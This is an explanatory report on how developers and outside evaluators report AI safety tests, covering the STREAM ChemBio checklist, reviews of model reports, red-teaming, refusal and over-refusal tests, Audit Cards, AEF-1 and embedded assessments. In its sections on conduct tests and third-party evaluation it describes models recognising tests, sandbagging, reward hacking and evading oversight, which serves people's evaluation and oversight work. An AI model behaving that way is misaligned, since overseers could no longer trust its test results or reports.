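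STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist for reporting safety tests and the conclusions drawn from them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out version 1, which still seems to be the latest version as of December 2026. It covers *ChemBio benchmarks*, which are those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. The team started from an earlier checklist by one of its members and revised it after comments from experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then scored two model reports with a near-final version to see whether their scores would be similar.

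### The 28 criteria of STREAM

The 28 criteria fall into six groups, and each criterion has a minimum level and a full-credit level. A report gets 1 mark for a criterion if it contains everything at the minimum level and all or most of what full credit requires. It gets 0.5 if it meets only the minimum, and 0 if it misses any part of the minimum, whatever other detail it includes. Graders apply the first five groups to each test separately and the sixth once to the whole report.

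The first group connects the test to a way in which someone could do harm.

| 1. Threat relevance | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Purpose of the test | The type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the AI capability of concern | The threat model and capability for this particular test, why the test is a good measure, and its main limits |
| (ii) Meaning of the score | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability, or a statement that it played no part in the risk assessment | The score ranges that would count, the reasons for them, and when the evaluators set them |
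| (iii) Example | One test item and one answer, with redactions if necessary | Whether the item is typical of the test |

The second group is the longest because open-ended answers need a grader. Criteria (iv-a) to (iv-c) apply if people grade the answers, and (v-a) to (v-c) apply if a model does. Neither set applies to multiple-choice tests.

| 2. Construction and grading | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
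|---|---|---|
| (i) Size | Number of items used | For a partial test, the full number and how the evaluators chose the items |
| (ii) Format | The form of the answers | Scoring details that readers could not guess, and any change to an outside designer's method |
| (iii) Answer key | The designers' affiliation, and their qualifications if the developer wrote or altered the test | Quality checks and the treatment of ambiguous questions |
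| (iv-a) Human graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number, recruitment and any training |
| (iv-b) Human grading | The instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| (iv-c) Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic for it |
| (v-a) Model grader | The underlying model | Any changes made to it |
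| (v-b) Model grading | The instructions and the basis for its marks | An example prompt, and how many gradings went into each score |
| (v-c) Check on the model grader | Whether the evaluators compared it with people, with another model or with nothing | A statistic for agreement and the share of the test compared, or a reason for not checking |

The last check is worth doing because there is evidence, cited by McCaslin and colleagues, that model graders recognise answers from their own model family and score them more leniently.

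The next two groups overlap with the fields for capability tests, but they give more weight to safeguards and to the worst result.

| 3. Elicitation and 4. Performance | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| 3(i) Version | The versions tested, whether any is identical to the released one, and whether it had its full safeguards | If the released version went untested, an estimate of how its abilities differ |
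| 3(ii) Safeguards | Which were active, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the result |
| 3(iii) Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold | Detail on each, including limits on time or tokens and any training data used |
| 4(i) Score | A suitable statistic, such as the average or the maximum | Clear labels, and a reason for the choice |
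| 4(ii) Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| 4(iii) Other conditions | Results under different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Statistics for each condition, or a reason for not testing others |

It is safer to test a model both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards is meant to show the model's full ability, but the extra training that removes refusals may also damage its abilities. In OpenAI's card for o1, a 2024 model, the version with safeguards did better on two ChemBio tests.

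The maximum score matters because one dangerous answer can do harm even if the average answer is useless. In the standard's hypothetical example, a model averages 47.3% under ordinary conditions and reaches 68.8% in its best run. With a better scaffold, more generous limits and only the best of five answers counted, its average rises to 63.7%.

| 5. Baseline | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
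|---|---|---|
| (i-a) People tested | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and likely bias |
| (i-b) Their score | A suitable statistic | Its uncertainty, and any difference between their test and the model's |
| (i-c) Their conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives, and the time they really took |
| (ii-a) No human baseline | The reason | Details that support the reason, such as the estimated cost |
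| (ii-b) Substitute | Another point of comparison | Why it is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The invented experts in the same document average 62%, so the choice of elicitation determines whether the model appears to score below them or match them. Elicitation also affects the experts' scores. People who are tired, badly paid or cut off from their usual software will score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer can make the opposite error by comparing each model only with the previous one, because each increase in capability then looks small even as the models become dangerous in absolute terms.

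| 6. Interpretation | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Conclusion | The judgement on capability and risk, and its effect on the developer's decisions | How much each test and other source of evidence contributed |
| (ii) Falsification | The results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance, in public or with a credible outside body |
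| (iii) Forecast | How performance might improve in the next three to six months, and for open models in the next 12 to 24 | Reasons, and when the model family might reach an important threshold |
| (iv) Time | Some account of how long the safety team had to interpret the results before release | A rough figure |
| (v) Disagreement | Whether any notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the developer dealt with them, or would have |

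### What a high STREAM mark doesn't show

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not the test itself, the developer's judgement or the safety of the model. A developer could therefore get full marks for describing an irrelevant test perfectly. The marks are still useful, because an outsider can only discover that a test is irrelevant if the report describes it properly. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every item on STREAM's list.

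Graders also count only what is in the report. If a developer links to a benchmark's original paper for the human baseline instead of stating it, the developer gets no mark for the baseline. This rule fits poorly with shared factsheets, but a developer can copy the few figures that readers need for the conclusion and link to the rest. The standard makes an exception for hazardous details, which a developer can omit without penalty if an independent party sees them and publishes an attestation.

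### Scores that rule a capability in or out

Criterion 1(ii), which covers what the score means, does the most to make the score usable as evidence. A *rule-out threshold* is a score below which evaluators conclude with high confidence that the model lacks a capability. A *rule-in threshold* is a score above which they conclude that the model has the capability.

McCaslin and colleagues work through a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices (science or engineering students) score 60%. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below the students is very unlikely to manage the real work. A score below 60% therefore rules out expert-level troubleshooting. If the model scores higher, the evaluators have to test further, because it may be good at multiple-choice questions but unable to help in a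 laboratory.

Some invented probabilities show how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose that before the test the evaluators think the model equally likely to have the capability or to lack it. A model that has it would score below 60% only 2% of the time, and a model that lacks it would do so 70% of the time. The probability that the model has the capability is then

- after a score below 60%: 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.70) ≈ 3%
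- after a score of 60% or more: 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.30) ≈ 77%

A low score almost rules out the capability, but a high score leaves considerable doubt about whether the model has it. To show that it does, the evaluators would need a different test, hard enough that a model without the capability would almost never pass.

For full credit, the developer reports the 60% threshold, explains the reasoning behind it and states that it set the threshold before the test. In the example, the developer registered the threshold with an outside body. It also acknowledges as a weakness that about 30% of the questions concern a narrow set of techniques that most attackers would not use.

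The example gives the threshold as a single figure, which makes scores close to it hard to interpret. If a model gets 55 of 100 questions right, its 95% interval runs from about 45% to 64%, which includes the 60% threshold. The developer should therefore decide in advance whether the score or the whole interval has to be below the threshold.

Refusals can also lead a developer to wrongly rule out a capability. The medical model scored 56% overall, below the 60% threshold, but 70% on the questions it answered. Its developer should repeat the test on a version that doesn't refuse and apply the threshold to that result.

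### Three model reports from spring 2025

Two months after STREAM appeared, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of the time, so the results show good practice rather than the average. For most tests, two of the three marked the report separately and then all three settled the differences, but only one did the first marking for Gemini. They then sent the marks to the companies for comment.

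The score for each criterion was the best mark that any test in any of the reports had earned. By that generous measure, the reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight. No report met the other seven, which included providing example questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the conclusion.

STREAM has 28 criteria and this count has 23. Reed and colleagues don't explain the difference, but counting alternative criteria only once accounts for it. The three criteria for human graders are alternatives to the three for model graders, and the three for a human baseline are alternatives to the two for its absence, so the total is 28 − 3 − 2 = 23. (The count can't be just the first five groups, which also add up to 23, because the seven criteria that nobody met include falsification, which is in the sixth.) Fewer criteria may apply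 to a single test. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline has three fewer for grading and one fewer for the baseline, which leaves 19, the figure for Google's tests.

No single test came near the combined 16:

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Selected tasks from LAB-Bench, on biology research | 11 of 23 (its best) |
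| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two tests, on virology and on weapons knowledge | 5 of 19 (its best) |

The gap between OpenAI's two tests is the more telling result, since both are in the same document. Much of the missing information must have been easy to provide. All three companies used some form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

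The comparison covers only three reports, the marks involve judgement, and all three markers had helped to write the standard. The reports are also several model generations old, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed. Their three case studies remain more useful than the counts because they show how a missing detail changes what a reader would conclude.

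In the o3 report, OpenAI gave Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) scores of 59% for both o3 and its predecessor, o1. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks one correct option. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct option and no wrong ones. With five options, a random guess succeeds one time in five in the easier format and one time in 31 in the harder one. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

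| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| One correct option (OpenAI) | 59% | 59% |
| All correct options (SecureBio) | 35% | 44% |

Both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format, which would hide the improvement. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report, and it had used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. Its report named the format, but a reader who didn't know how much the format mattered would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the trend. The VCT remains in use, including in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the test format still belongs beside any VCT score.

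The second case is a missing baseline. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six ChemBio tests, and the new model did somewhat better on each. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, which is a much more serious finding than a modest improvement on last year's model. The comparison on the virology test is unfair, though, because the experts answered in a harder format than Gemini did.

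The third case, from Anthropic's report, was a private test of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions". Readers could not tell whether the questions asked for facts or plans, or whether a general summary would count as a correct answer. One sample question with the dangerous words blacked out would have removed most of this uncertainty, with little risk of contaminating the other 32.

### Uplift studies, red-teaming and refusal tests

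STREAM's 28 criteria are for benchmarks, and several of the most important safety tests are something else. A *human uplift study* compares people who attempt a task with the AI model and people who attempt it without. For its layout, a developer can borrow from medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines cover the reporting of clinical trials. McCaslin and colleagues also interviewed people who had run such studies, and the answers suggest what to record:

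- How the evaluators defined and recruited "novices". A company's own employees are convenient but may have more technical skill than many attackers.
- What the group without the model could use. Search engines now include AI answers, so a control group with ordinary internet access may get AI help after all.
- How the evaluators enforced the rules. Participants can consult a chatbot at home or talk to one another, and in a shared laboratory one person's mistake can contaminate another's samples.
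- What training, tools and safeguards came with the model. People who don't know that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment will get less help from it.
- How the task differs from the real threat. For safety, participants usually make a harmless substitute, and a study of a few days can't show what someone might learn in months.

Group size matters as much as any of these. If 12 of 20 people succeed with the model and 8 of 20 succeed without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −10 to +50. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift" even though the study is compatible with a very large uplift. The interval should appear next to the result so that readers don't mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no uplift.

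The result of *red-teaming*, or adversarial testing, depends on how hard the attackers try, so the record should give their skills, the hours they spent, their access to the model, the safeguards in place and what counted as a success. It should also describe the most serious successful attack and state whether the developer fixed the weakness and retested the model. "No successful jailbreak" means little on its own. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so this calculation probably understates their chance of success.

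A *refusal test* measures how often a model declines harmful requests. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so the record should also include the rate of *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Because harmless requests are much more common, even a low over-refusal rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one biology request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter stops 96% of the harmful requests and 5% of the rest. It will block about 52 harmless requests for every harmful one.

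Developers adjust this balance after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had published the model's system card on 9 June. A refusal rate measured in June therefore doesn't describe the product available in August, even if the underlying model was the same. Every refusal result needs the date and version of the safeguards, and a rule for scoring partial answers, such as a warning followed by the harmful information.

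### Tests of the model's own conduct

Some tests examine what a model does when acting on its own, for instance whether it lies about its work, breaks a rule to finish a task or tries to avoid oversight. The record should describe the situation, the model's instructions and tools, the number of runs, and who or what judged the conduct. The exact instructions are essential because deleting a log unprompted is evidence of a different tendency than deleting it after being told to succeed at any cost.

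The model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Developers look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning or in its internal activity. Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's latest system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a heading for "verbalized grader awareness", which covers remarks of this kind. A developer can make such findings useful by splitting the results, as in this invented test of 1,000 runs:

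| | Runs | Runs with misconduct | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model remarked that it might be in a test | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| It made no such remark | 600 | 18 | 3% |
| All runs | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The 3% rate in runs without a remark may be a better guide to ordinary use than the overall rate of 2%. Even 3% could be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Awareness also may not have caused the better conduct, since the runs that looked artificial may have differed in other ways.

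A model that recognises a capability test, such as a test of dangerous knowledge, could underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score would then not rule out that the model has the capability. A developer that relies on a rule-out threshold should report what it did to check for sandbagging.

### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's judgement on its newest model shows how a developer ties a conclusion to evidence that isn't a single percentage. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two names refer to the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The biology results are for Mythos, so they describe the model under its more permissive safeguards.

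Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, defines the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic updated the CB-2 threshold in the summer of 2026, so a comparison with older judgements has to account for the wording in force at the time.

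In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The system card describes exercises in which participants worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders then rated the reports. The passages that Mowshowitz quotes contain evidence on both sides:

| Finding | Bearing on CB-2 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
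| No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Against | Depends on the graders' judgement |
| The model cites literature of only shallow relevance and overrates the novelty of small changes | Against | A description, with no rate attached |
| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | For | An estimate, and more ambitious reports would also raise it |
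| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other called the task impossible within 16 hours without the model | For | Participants' opinions, with no mention of a control group |

The conclusion follows reasonably well. The model saves specialists a great deal of time on reading and computation, but it lacks the judgement that CB-2 concerns, and the plans it helps to produce are still not feasible. However, the teams reported significant problems with the software around the model, which were not necessarily caused by the model itself. They might have done better with better tools, so the low feasibility score may partly reflect weak elicitation.

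Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross CB-2, but asks what kind of higher number would have crossed it. Anthropic meets STREAM's criterion 6(i) by stating a conclusion and connecting it to evidence, while Mowshowitz's question concerns criterion 6(ii), on falsification. Mowshowitz expects that some future model will bring a step change, and doubts that this method will detect it in advance. The doubt seems justified, because a developer can describe every increase as modest if each release is a little better than the last and nobody has specified what result would matter.

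A fixed rule would be hard to write for evidence of this kind, and Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh everything together. They still recommend that developers publish an indicative set of results in advance, which they can revise later if they explain why. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets three of five conditions, such as raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points or leading more than half of an expert panel to call for stronger safeguards. For CB-2, Anthropic could name a feasibility score that would change its decision, such as 6 out of 10 from two separate teams. Readers of the next system card would then know how far a score of 3 is from that threshold.

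## Reporting who evaluated the model, with what access and on what terms

A developer benefits from a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge, so readers tend to trust an outside evaluator more. But the developer usually decides who the outside evaluators are, what they can access and what they may publish. These terms matter most for a *null result*, in which an evaluator looks for a dangerous ability or behaviour and reports finding none. Suppose the developer of the medical model writes in its system card: "An independent organisation tested the model for two weeks and found no significant biological risk." Without knowing the terms, readers can't tell whether this is strong evidence or almost none.

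### How the terms change a null result

The evaluator's name and skills matter because testers can miss what they don't understand. For example, a software tester may not be able to tell whether the model's laboratory advice would work, but a virologist can.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or in free use of its models, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline, and no payment depends on the result. If payment did depend on the result, a null result would be worth very little as evidence. A fixed fee weakens the evaluator's incentive to please the developer but doesn't remove it, because the developer still decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

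Readers also need to know how the developer chose the evaluator and whether it could block the report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, safety claims about AI rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected. This slightly overstates the problem, since government institutes also test models, but selection by companies is a real concern. If a model has a 50% chance of a serious flaw, and a competent evaluator finds such a flaw half the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result still leaves a one in three chance that the flaw exists.

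- If the developer hires one evaluator, who publishes whatever happens, a null result lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50) ≈ 33%.
- If the developer hires five, can block their reports and publishes one null result, the probability barely moves. At least one of five evaluators would miss a real flaw 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time, so the probability is still 0.97 / (0.97 + 1) ≈ 49%.

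A published report may be honest and careful without showing how many other reports there could have been. The developer should therefore state how many evaluators it engaged and whether all of them were free to publish.

A developer that chooses the tests can leave out those its model does badly on, and a null result then covers only the remaining tests. If the developer has also seen the questions, it may have trained the model on them.

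The version tested and the timing of the test also limit what a null result shows. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. A null result from the last two weeks before release provides no evidence about what earlier versions did inside the company.

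The kind of access matters at least as much:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a null result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (prompts in, answers out) | Test the product as customers use it | Whether refusals hid an ability |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written reasoning) | Look for signs that the model recognised the test or held back | Intentions that the model didn't write down |
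| A version without safeguards | Measure what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards | How well the released safeguards work |
| The weights, or permission to train the model further | Examine the model's internals, or imitate an attacker who retrains it | What a better-funded attacker could achieve |
| Internal documents and staff | Check claims about training, monitoring and internal use | Whatever the developer didn't show |

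Reasoning traces can give evaluators information that a model's answers leave out. Apollo, an outside evaluator that studies whether models deceive their developers, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it wasn't sandbagging. An evaluator with black-box access could have reported only this reassuring result. But OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo also read the traces and found clear signs, in 52% of these runs and 0% of the comparison runs, that the model suspected an alignment test.

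The disclosure should give staff time and computing budget as well as dates, because "two weeks" could mean the work of ten people or one. A model that shows no misconduct in 1,000 runs could still misbehave in about 0.3% of runs, or 3,000 times a day at a company that runs it a million times daily. Capability scores also depend on the computing budget. When UK AISI raised the token limit on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound, which is especially sensible for null results.

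### Audit Cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for reporting this kind of context. They use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model by an organisation, including its developer. They based the template on 25 papers on evaluation and auditing and refined it after interviewing 10 experts.

Evaluators who fill in an Audit Card report on six features and follow three principles throughout, which are to justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit their limitations. Staufer and colleagues measured how much of this evaluators already reported by scoring 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025. They gave each item 2 for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none.

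| Part of the card | What to report | Average mark out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for the methods and metrics | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to bear on real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | Expertise, track record and possible biases | 0.75 |
| What | Scope, goal, plans to repeat the test, and what would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
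| How | Procedure, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | Level of access, safeguards, time, computing and money | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Selection of the evaluators, payment, contracts and conflicts of interest | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent review, contact details, a route for corrections, and a plain summary | 1.10 |

Access and resources, and integrity, were the two lowest-scoring features, and they most affect what a null result means. Only seven of the 20 reports gave any information on access and resources, only three gave any on integrity, and none got full marks on either. The three with a mark for integrity all came from developers (one from Cohere and two from Google) and mostly described contracts with the people who supplied human baselines. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including METR, Apollo and the UK and US institutes, all got zero for integrity,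 although independence matters most for these evaluators.

Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. None named conditions that would make its result obsolete, such as heavy retraining or a new use for the model. Practice also varied within companies, and the averages for Google DeepMind's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the evaluation process, but only two required or recommended it about access and resources. One of the two was the EU's AI Act, read together with a draft of its Code of Practice.

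The marks are coarse, and they measure how thoroughly people reported their tests, not how well they tested. A report could get full marks for review by explaining why there had been none. The sample also predates AEF-1 and the final EU Code, so current reports may do better. The interviews suggest that the gap arose because people in the field mostly judged evaluators informally, by reputation, and some report writers thought good technical detail was enough to prove quality. That may work among a few dozen specialists, but it doesn't help a hospital's purchasing team. Developers can add the missing items to their system cards, since an Audit Card need not be a separate document.

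### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

Evaluators have since written their own standard, AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that the non-profit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* dates the standard to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for the evaluator to publish with its report.

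SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the Virology Capabilities Test, helped to write AEF-1 and has published how it applies each part:

- **Access.** SecureBio requests a version close to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It states what it got, and whether that was enough.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, and discloses either way. It refuses payment that depends on results, and lets no developer control its work.
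- **Autonomy.** It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text.
- **Methods and results.** It lists the evaluations, settings, results, model configurations and dates of access.
- **Sensitive information.** The developer sees the report in advance and can point out confidential business information. It cannot remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

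SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1. When disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's to prevent others from quoting its findings out of context. It keeps a *holdout set* of tasks that it shares with nobody. If a model scores 80% on the tasks that others have seen and 60% on equally hard holdout tasks, contamination is a likely explanation.

SecureBio gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. This conflicts with the case for publishing item-level results. SecureBio's choice seems right for dangerous knowledge, but an evaluator that withholds item-level results should say so.

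### Conflicts of interest that AEF-1 misses

The fullest criticism of AEF-1, Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), compares the standard with the rules of medical and scientific journals and finds several gaps. One question on the checklist is whether any staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator who left the company last month, or is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

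When METR assessed Anthropic in November, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist entry on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have volunteered the information. A less scrupulous evaluator could have left it out and still answered the checklist question correctly.

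AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so, and only requires a competitor's stake to be disclosed. Anthropic invested in the AI company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Ties to a competitor, unlike ties to the developer, give an evaluator a motive to find faults, which makes its null results more convincing and its criticism less so. Readers therefore need to know whether an evaluator's ties are to the developer or to a competitor.

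The cases show ties that the checklist misses, but they don't show that those ties changed a result, so they don't fully support Bak-Coleman's conclusion that the evaluations are "clearly captured". An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces shared funders and staff among the network's members. These links are also a reason for disclosure, but they don't prove bias. A developer or evaluator can close most of the checklist's gaps by covering the past four years, current job talks, close family, funders' stakes in AI companies and ties to competitors.

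Disclosure can't remove an evaluator's fear of losing future access. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the subject.

### Editorial control and confidentiality

Developers have published guidance too, but it mostly concerns method. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluators first state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. The choice of harness depends on the claim, because a comparison needs the same conditions for every model, while a capability claim needs the strongest realistic setup. A null result from a standard harness may therefore support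 the claim that a model is no better than the previous one, but not the claim that it is unable to do the task.

Evaluators should then check for refusals, contamination, sandbagging, faulty questions and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after its reviewers disqualified successes achieved by reward hacking.

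OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If a model completes a harmful task in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $5, one success costs $250 on average. That amount would deter few attackers, even though an evaluator might describe a 2% success rate as negligible.

The playbook contains no terms on who controls the report. OpenAI's account from November 2025 does, in excerpts from its contracts. Assessors may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has reviewed it and approved it in writing. The contracts treat results from unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the contract terms as confidential. Read strictly, they require an assessor to get permission even to describe the conditions it worked under. The restrictions affect testing before release most, because one excerpt exempts research on versions that are already public.

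OpenAI says it needs to approve what testers publish so that it can protect confidential information and check the facts. Checking is useful because a developer may know that a tester misconfigured the model. But the right to approve a report also lets the company block it, even if it never does. A disclosure should therefore distinguish between the rights to comment on, redact and approve a report.

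The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' association, lists three functions of third-party assessments: confirming a developer's claims, adding robustness through independent methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Naming the function helps readers because an outside review of a developer's method is weaker evidence than an outside test that gets the same result. For its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its worst-case tests rather than repeat them, because few organisations had the equipment.

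| Document | Who controls the report | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's practices under AEF-1 | The evaluator | Hazardous details and protected information, but not poor results |
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | The evaluator writes, and OpenAI approves | Results from unreleased models, the evaluator's work and the contract |
| OpenAI's playbook, 2026 | No terms | Details of method that raise security or confidentiality concerns |
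| Frontier Model Forum's report, 2025 | No binding terms, since it outlines members' practices | Left to assessments that are "secure" and "fit-for-purpose" |

SecureBio's terms are the better default because they let readers take a published null result as the evaluator's own conclusion. They also seem workable with a large developer, since SecureBio has published its own report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

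### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 the debate shifted from testing models to placing evaluators inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes these *embedded* evaluators, who get access like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and can therefore examine how the company uses and monitors its own models. Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access. Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft expressed support.

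Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, have full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them publish their disagreements.
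3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies do not retaliate, and evaluators' funding survives an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from the data of customers and other third parties.

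The fourth condition addresses the fear of losing future work, which AEF-1's checklist can't address. The list of permitted redactions is much narrower than the category of "confidential information" in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

Even when an evaluator has full access, readers can't interpret a null result unless they know what the evaluator tested and what result would have counted against the company. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* makes this point. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around a safety claim that evaluators try to verify or falsify. Suppose a developer claims that its monitors catch dangerous actions by its internal AI agents. An embedded evaluator could stage 200 harmless imitations and count the alerts. If the monitors catch 170, the evaluator can report a detection rate of 85%,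 which is more informative than a statement that it had full access and saw no problems.

The clearest implementation so far is at OpenAI, which announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Its protocols include terms on dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The pilots fall short of the September promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of partners but reaches the same conclusion, as does one of the partners.

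Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets a good example by disclosing the terms before the work starts. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's internal alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that is only for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the work, approves the staff, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This practice is worth copying because it lets readers see where the evaluator wanted to look but couldn't.

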